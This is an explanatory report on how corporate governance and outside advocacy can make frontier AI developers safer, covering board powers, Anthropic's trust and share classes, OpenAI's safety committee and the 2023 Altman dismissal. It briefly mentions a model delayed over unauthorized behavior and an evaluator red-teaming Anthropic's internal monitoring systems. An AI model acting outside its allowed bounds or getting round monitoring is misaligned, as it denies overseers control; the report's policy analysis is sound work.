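# Corporate governance and independent advocacy as ways to make frontier AI developers safer

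## What are the two approaches, and what would count as success?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People who fear that such models could help someone build a biological weapon, or could act outside human control, have two broad ways to make these companies more careful. Corporate governance works through people with authority inside the company, mainly directors, trustees and executives, and to a lesser degree staff. Independent advocacy works from outside, through donor-funded groups that press companies, the public and lawmakers for change. Both seek risk-reducing policies, meaning rules or practices that lower the chance of severe harm at some cost to the company.

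OpenAI made a typical decision of this kind on 28 September 2026, when it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", and Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company would not release it.

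Waiting has a price. The developer has already paid to train the model, and each month on the shelf is a month of lost sales in which customers may settle on a rival's product. Two months after OpenAI's decision, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). (Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is thin evidence, but investors do not always punish a delay.)

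### Who can change the decision

Suppose a developer's chief executive wants to launch a finished model on Monday, before its safeguards are ready. The quickest way to stop the launch is for the chief executive to reconsider. Otherwise, directors can vote to delay it or replace the chief executive. Some companies also have trustees who choose the directors, though the trustees may have no say over the launch itself. An employee can withhold a safety sign-off, write to the board, resign or go to the authorities. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids retaliation against staff who handle critical safety incidents and report substantial dangers to public safety, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

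Nobody outside the company has a vote on the launch. A campaigner can make it embarrassing, so that customers or recruits hesitate. A watchdog can show that the company is breaking its own published promises. Donors decide which of these groups have enough money to operate. A legislator can make such launches unlawful, but probably not in time to stop this one. The main strength of the outside route is that the chief executive cannot fire any of these people, and its main weakness is that they all need somebody else to act, such as a worried director or a court.

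Some groups don't fit neatly into either approach. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarizes a survey of nine kinds of actor who can improve how AI companies govern themselves, including investors, business partners, competitors and the media. Investors, for example, can vote on shareholder resolutions and help replace the board, but they have no part in running the company.

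### What a board does

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its rules matter most here. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Directors usually work part-time and leave daily management to executives, but they set long-term strategy and hire and fire the executives. Unless the company's own rules differ, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can bind the company. A board may also delegate much of its power to a committee of its members.

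Under the Delaware Code, shareholders normally elect directors at an annual meeting, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them with or without cause. Shareholders may therefore vote out a director who blocks a profitable launch. However, a company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. AI companies have used this exception. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its board through special shares. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the commercial company.

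Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the organization they serve. Loyalty rules out self-dealing and breaking the law for profit, and it requires good-faith efforts to see that the company complies with regulation. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read management's material critically. *The Delaware Way*, an official guide from the State of Delaware, explains that courts generally step in over lack of care only for gross negligence. Under the "business judgment rule," they do not second-guess a careful, good-faith decision by directors without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly.

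So a board can lawfully delay releasing the finished model, but in most cases the law doesn't require it to. The board's choice then depends mostly on habit and pressure, and in an ordinary company both favor profit, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a PBC.

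The duty is weaker than it sounds. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, members of the public cannot enforce it. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November 2026, $2 million bought about 18,800 shares. A modest fund could therefore bring a case, but someone harmed by a reckless launch would need another legal basis. Directors also satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

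The first court ruling directly on these duties came in July 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* A financing would raise two investors' holdings from about 25% of a PBC to nearly 85%, and other shareholders complained that the directors had not tested the market for a better price. The judge dismissed the claims, holding that PBC directors selling control have no duty simply to get the highest price. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a disinterested, informed board with a rational purpose should have wide protection. That protection would help a board that wants to delay a model but fears its shareholders, and would help a board that wants to launch just as much. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had already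 complained that a benefit corporation can use the public interest as a pretext, with little in the law to stop it.

A nonprofit goes further. The IRS, the American tax authority, describes nonprofits as organizations not organized to make a profit, which typically issue no stock. Without shareholders, nobody can vote the directors out for neglecting returns. But the nonprofit also can't sell shares to fund frontier models, which are extremely expensive. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, found that donations fell short, and created a for-profit arm that could take investment. A nonprofit's board also tends to choose its own successors, so a board that drifts from its mission may face little correction.

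### Safety frameworks

A board needs something more specific than a duty of care when it decides about a model. Most frontier AI developers now have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The company generally sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests its models against it, and adds safeguards when a model reaches it. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company holds the model back. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

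METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the policies had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. However, each company writes its own policy and can change it. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a "voluntary framework".

### Advocates, evaluators and lobbyists

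An independent advocacy organization is a mainly donor-funded group outside the companies that campaigns to change their conduct or the law. Its staff write research, brief journalists and legislators, build coalitions and organize open letters. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments is a well-known example.

In the United States, a charity under section 501(c)(3) can offer donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only to a limited extent and may not take part in election campaigns. A "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, and may campaign in elections as long as that is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). Donors generally cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) as charitable contributions,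 although some gifts may count as business expenses, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. Donors who want to fund lobbying for a new law therefore often give up the charitable deduction.

Trade associations, which represent companies, have the same freedom to lobby. An advocate and a company's lobbyist may both talk to the same legislator about safety, but they differ in who pays them and who can tell them to stop.

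External evaluators test models or review a company's claims about risk, and they need not campaign for anything. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free use of them. In March 2026, METR described how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A campaigner without inside access could not have done this. But the work required Anthropic's permission, and a company can withdraw permission. Campaigners don't need permission, but they mostly have to work from public information, including what evaluators publish.

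### Four tests of success

Four tests of success are whether a company adopts a policy that reduces risk, whether it keeps the policy when doing so becomes costly, whether it complies with the policy, and whether rivals adopt it too. Announcements are easy to count but are a poor measure of success.

A developer's board could resolve in March not to sell any new model until an outside laboratory has spent thirty days checking whether it helps with biological weapons and the company has fixed whatever the laboratory finds. Newspapers would report the promise, and campaigners would claim a victory. The promise would have passed the test of adoption, but if the next model were half a year away, the company would not yet have had to delay a sale or fix anything.

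In September the model is ready, and a rival has just launched a similar one. The board changes "thirty days" to "up to thirty days". This is legal, but the policy has not survived. Managers then give the laboratory six days. It finds two problems, and they launch anyway, planning to fix both in the next version. The company has now broken even the weaker rule, although the March headline is still accurate. Meanwhile no competitor has copied any version of the policy, so a person looking for help with a weapon can try several other models.

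In practice, a policy can pass one of these tests while partly failing another. Anthropic published the first version of its RSP in September 2023 and still says its approach should be "exportable". METR's count shows that the general idea did spread. But Anthropic later dropped one of the most demanding parts of the early RSP, a unilateral commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that some commitments only make sense if other companies match them.

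Compliance is the hardest of the four to see from outside. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers, since January 2026, to publish a framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Because directors must try to keep the company within the law, their duty of loyalty now seems to include following a framework that was once only a promise. But legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

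A policy can pass all four tests and still protect nobody if the safeguard it demands does not work. A success also does not show who caused it. The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. OpenAI's researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company also announced the model's delay amid a wider industry push to slow down, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It is unclear how much each of these mattered.

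### Where people disagree

Some people think the insiders who control decisions matter most. A company may decide on a launch within days, based on test results that outsiders never see, whereas a law takes months or years. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that regulators may know much less than the companies, may come under the companies' influence, and cannot easily follow research abroad. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) likewise doubts that a central government regulator would adapt fast enough. On this view, safety efforts should focus on who sits on the board and who runs the company.

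Others answer that good people in those seats cannot resist competitive pressure for long. A cautious developer may lose investors and engineers to a bolder one, and someone still builds the dangerous model. This is a collective action problem, because all would gain if everyone held back, but each loses by holding back alone. They argue that only outside pressure or law can bind every company at once. They can cite OpenAI's directors, who dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and had him back within about a week. Another example is Amodei, who runs a company built around safety and now wants mandatory testing and a law that blocks models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept pace.

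A third group thinks each approach depends on the other, though its members disagree about how to combine them. SB 53 is a modest example of a combination, since the state enforces a framework that the company writes. Ball would have government authorize private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would consider lighter regulation for companies with stronger internal governance, and perhaps one or a few government-appointed directors. They also warn that an impressive-looking board may lead regulators to oversee the company less than they should.

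## Who has the legal power to stop a release at each company?

Suppose a safety team at each of the five companies tests a new model and finds that it gives a beginner real help with a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards fail about one time in twenty. The executives think that is good enough and want to launch on Friday, but the team objects. Whether the launch goes ahead depends on who must hear about the objection, who can overrule the executives, and who can remove that person.

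Most legal powers over a company are powers to choose its directors, and they work much more slowly than a power over the release itself. A person with the power to halt a release can use it the day before launch, while one who can only choose directors has to find people who agree, seat them, and wait for them to outvote or replace the chief executive. The prospect of being replaced may make an executive more careful months in advance, but it does not stop an imminent launch.

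### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, which gives its directors room to delay a model. But Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so even well-meaning directors have reason to please investors. To counter this, it created "a different kind of stockholder", the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share and has no financial stake.

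The public offering added more special shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator before the sale, sets out five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
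| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One of those four has an additional approval requirement. The founders' 50.1% share is a majority, so it alone decides the other three seats.

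The founders hold a much larger share of the votes than of the stock. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The same filing equates 846.8 million shares with about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of it. They keep their 50.1% of the votes even if they give away most of their stock, as they have pledged to do.

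The founders hold this power as a group. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once widely used staggered terms to defend against hostile takeovers, because they prevent a buyer from replacing the whole board at a single annual meeting.

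### Who the trustees are

Four of the trust's five seats were filled at the time of the offering. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist who helped discover the accelerating expansion of the universe. He also belongs to JASON, a scientific group that advises the US government on national security.

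The trustees are distinguished, but most are not specialists in AI risk. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before appointing a trustee, they must notify the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic is one because of the trust's power over the board. The advance notice gives management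 time to argue against a candidate, but not a veto.

### The disputed launch at Anthropic

A safety team that wants to stop a release has to start with the executives. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found it unclear from the company's prospectus who has the final say over a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told him he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board.

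If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, backs the launch, someone trying to stop it would naturally turn next to the board's safety and risk committee. In late October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Both hold seats that the trust fills. They are only two of the seven directors, so unless the board has delegated the decision to them, they need other directors' votes.

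If every seat is full and every director is present, it takes four votes to stop the launch. The trust elects four directors, so if the three whom the founders elect side with management, all four of the trust's directors must vote to stop it.

The margin was even thinner before the offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May 2026, when Jay Kreps resigned. That left the board with three directors from the trust, the two Amodeis, and one director chosen by investors. So the trust had lost its majority without any rule change, because it had not filled the seat. The charter then let the chief executive break ties, so even if all three of the trust's directors had voted to hold the model back, Dario Amodei could have launched it with the support of his sister and the investors' director.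 A tie would probably have been enough without that rule too, because executives who already have authority to launch don't need a new vote, and objectors need a majority to stop them.

The trustees themselves cannot order a delay. Anthropic's S-1 says they have no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise, and they can replace one of their directors who favors the launch with somebody more cautious. A board with a cautious majority could then dismiss Amodei. These are substantial powers, but they are an awkward way to settle a dispute over one product.

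The trustees also might not hear of the dispute in time. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary launch may not trigger the warning, because customers buy access to the model rather than the model itself.

The people lowest in the company are the most exposed to removal if they object to a release. Executives manage the safety team and can reassign or dismiss its members, within the limits of employment law and SB 53's protections for whistleblowers, but they cannot remove a director. The founders can use their share to replace the three directors elected by the general vote, but only the trust can remove its four. The main risk for a trustee who pushes hard for delay is that the other trustees may not renew the appointment when the year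 is up.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Critics have long suspected that the trust is weaker than it looks. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

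In 2023 Anthropic said it expected most changes to the trust to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But it had also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power over more board seats. Anthropic gave no percentages, and its charter has changed since then.

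Anthropic defended the override on the grounds that the trust is an experiment. It argued that a structure anyone can easily undo is useless when the stakes are high, but that people rarely get something like this right on the first try, and a mistake nobody can correct could be worse. It also said it was not yet ready to offer the trust as an example for others. This is a reasonable case for having some override, but it doesn't help an outsider judge how hard the override is to use, which depends on the exact terms.

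In early October 2026, loops searched the company's pre-offering certificate of incorporation for those terms and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. The certificate allowed the trust's special share to be converted into an ordinary one, but only with the consent of both the trust and supermajorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate "Voting Agreement", which might bind the trustees in their choice of directors, was not public either.

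Two weeks later Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's terms as undisclosed and said the trust could block important company decisions. The S-1's cover describes a narrower power, in which the Class T share elects and removes directors but otherwise has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The trust's four directors could block a great deal if they voted together, but that power would belong to them as directors rather than to the trust.

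The public offering has changed who might overrule the trust. By Zinner's account of the final prospectus, Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the sale, in Class N shares, which have no general vote. Public investors can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote. While the founders' share lasts, it has become hard to imagine profit-minded investors, the obvious threat to a trust like this, overruling it.

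After a close reading of the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. The Class E shares seem partly meant for this. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders cannot remove the trust's power with their 50.1% alone, and employees who think the founders are behaving recklessly can refuse to help.

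That is a real check, but in the Friday launch example, two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president, who want to launch. Employees often own stock too, and a long delay could cost them money. So the people the trust is supposed to restrain would be among those best placed to override it.

The trustees' independence is also disputed. Anthropic's board picked the original five, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in that choice could help preserve the mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic answers that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, and that the trust's legal purpose obliges them to see that the company balances profit against the public good. Only Shah remains from the original five, and Anthropic says the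 trust itself appointed Bernanke. The company therefore has a less direct role in choosing trustees than it did in 2023, though a body that selects its own members tends to keep choosing similar people.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has given a body outside its management direct power over releases. The company turned its commercial operations into a PBC in October 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of it. A shareholder with that stake could not normally fill the board against the other shareholders' wishes, but the Foundation can because its right to appoint and remove directors does not depend on how much it owns.

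A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general confirms that right. The attorney general oversees charities in the state and could have opposed the restructuring, which outside groups had campaigned against. The memorandum sets the conditions under which the attorney general would not oppose it.

The memorandum's most important condition for a disputed launch is that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can require changes to safety procedures, including halting a model's release. It can do so even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. The memorandum also obliges the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, whereas an ordinary PBC director has to balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

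OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, however, gives the initial release decision to the chief executive. When the safety team objects, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and may reject the group's advice.

The SSC can reverse Altman's decision without firing anyone. In the example, it could tell OpenAI on Thursday not to launch. But because Altman decides first, the committee's members need to learn of the dispute before Friday, and in enough detail to contradict people who know the model far better than they do. A safety team that believes its warning was weakened as it passed up through management would do well to contact the committee directly.

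The SSC's members depend in turn on the Foundation's board. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Altman belonged to both when the restructuring took effect. A director could therefore support a launch as a member of the company's board, then have to decide as a member of the Foundation's board whether to back a committee that wants to stop it. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

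OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. Both can study a release without being responsible for the company's profits. However, a majority made up of directors who sit on both boards could outvote them on the Foundation's board.

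Aprill thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business. She also points out that companies like OpenAI have to publish very little about how they are governed.

On paper, OpenAI's committee has more power in the Friday dispute than any body outside Anthropic's management. It can act on the model directly, while Anthropic's trustees have to act through directors. The trustees are further removed from the business, though, since they have no seats on the company's board and are meant to have no financial stake in the result. An ideal arrangement would probably give a body like the trust the same power to halt a release that the SSC has, but neither company has done this.

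### Google, Meta and xAI

The other three companies have not given any body outside management a comparable safety mandate, and one or two people control the votes at each company.

Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and together they have slightly more than half of the votes. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not have voting control.

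A safety team at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, would take its objection to internal councils. The laboratory's Frontier Safety Framework names an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that may review the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. These councils answer to management, so Pichai can overrule them. Alphabet's board can overrule Pichai, and Page and Brin can replace the board. Page and Brin could probably stop a launch easily if they shared the team's worry, but if they wanted the launch, the team would have nobody above them to appeal to. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure inside Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

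At Meta, the power to stop a release rests almost entirely with Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive, whose shares with ten votes each give him a majority of the shareholder votes. A safety team can object to its managers, who can take the objection to him. The other directors could formally vote against him, but he can replace them. Meta accepts binding decisions from an independent Oversight Board on whether to restore or remove particular posts on its social networks, but the board has no authority over the release of AI models.

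xAI began as a public benefit corporation and had given up that status by 2024. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and controls its shareholder votes, so he can both order the launch and choose the directors who might object. An xAI employee who disagrees has to persuade him or look for help outside.

The safety team's best legal help from outside the company may be California's SB 53, which it can cite if Friday's launch would break the company's own published safety framework. The law applies to all five developers, but it matters more at Google, Meta and xAI, where the safety team has no trust or safety committee to turn to. However, any penalties would come after the launch, and a court case could take months.

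## Do boards and trustees use that power when it is costly?

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used the strongest power a board has and dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave the board. No other board of a frontier AI developer has fought its chief executive so openly, so people often cite this case when they debate whether boards can restrain these companies.

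### The crisis at OpenAI, day by day

At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University center on security and technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier in 2023 and had not been replaced. Four directors were therefore a majority, which they would not have been if those three seats had been filled.

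On Friday, 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman. In a public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only just before the public did.

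On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in communication with him, not because of malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

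By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to resign. The signatories threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which they said had promised them all jobs. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman's victory was partial, since he and Brockman stayed off the new board at first and he accepted an investigation. He regained his board seat the following March.

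### Why the board lost

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, and no court overturned the dismissal. They reinstated him because the employees and investors OpenAI needed were free to go elsewhere.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and had a license to OpenAI's technology, so it could have carried on much of the work with OpenAI's staff. Many employees had reason to want a quick settlement, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many also admired Altman, and the board had given them almost no reason to doubt him.

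According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." A nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might do better to close its business than to run it recklessly. But closing OpenAI that week would have been worse for the mission than giving in, because most of its staff would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could supervise them.

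### Was it a fight about safety?

Safety concerns probably did not directly prompt OpenAI's old board to remove Altman. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or warning to the people most affected. The review is limited as evidence because OpenAI released only a summary, and Stokel-Walker notes that the precise dynamics are still contested.

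In 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that's right, the dispute still had much to do with safety, because a director who can't rely on what the chief executive says about safety testing can't know when to object to a launch.

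So the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a board produced test results showing that a model was dangerous and then refused to release it. The directors never described a specific danger, so OpenAI's staff never had to weigh one against their support for Altman. Perhaps many of them would have backed the board if they had been told of one. It's also hard to tell how much the board failed because boards in general are weak and how much because this one made mistakes. It had no public explanation ready and seems not to have expected the revolt.

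The case does show that it is very hard for a board to dismiss a popular chief executive. Holding back a single model is much less disruptive, because the staff keep their jobs and their leader, and the investors still own a valuable company. This is a reason to prefer the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now has, over a power that works only by replacing people.

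A chief executive could also make dismissal easier for the board by publicly promising staff in advance not to fight it, and asking them not to fight it either. The promise would not be legally binding, but a chief executive's power over a board comes largely from employees' loyalty, and employees would find it harder to revolt on behalf of someone who had asked them not to.

The failed attempt did lasting harm to the people who wanted more caution. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) judged that the new directors seemed less worried about catastrophic harm. He also reported that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the old board was replaced, though some may have left for other reasons. Still, a board considering a similar move has to weigh what it would lose if it failed.

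### The trust's record at Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has never had a public fight with the company. Its most visible work has been choosing directors. It picked Jay Kreps, who led the data company Confluent, in 2024, and later picked Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Hastings was the board's lead independent director when Anthropic filed to go public, according to KSL.

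All four had run or helped run large organizations, and none had made a career in AI safety, though Narasimhan comes from the drug industry, where companies routinely spend years testing a product before they may sell it.

On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted. The majority lasted only weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. Although filling board seats is its main power, the trust left his seat empty for months, during the run-up to a stock market listing that rewrote the company's voting rules. A careful search takes time, and the trustees may have seen no urgent need to fill the seat.

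In August 2026, the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he was lenient with Anthropic as a trustee. However, trustees have a reason not to annoy executives they might later want a job from. Barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove this doubt.

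The best evidence that the trustees influence releases is a Financial Times report that they encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The trust is meant to affect decisions like this, and a limited release costs money. But the trustees didn't order it, and Anthropic's executives had their own reasons to be careful with a model that could help hackers, so they might have limited the release even without the trust.

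In one situation, the trustees can do more than advise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to assess its models' dangers in a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. But according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already create.

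A second opinion makes sense here because a company losing ground to a rival is tempted to argue that "somebody else will do it anyway." If the trustees ever refuse, or demand changes before approving, that would be much better evidence of their independence than any appointment. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets these approvals before it proceeds, and how it would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust.

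Outsiders can do little if the trustees neglect their job. Under the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its prospectus, outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and they must keep that stake until the case ends. At Anthropic's share price in late November 2026, such a stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but the trustees run the trust, and the trust is supposed to oversee the other two.

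### The record of OpenAI's safety committee

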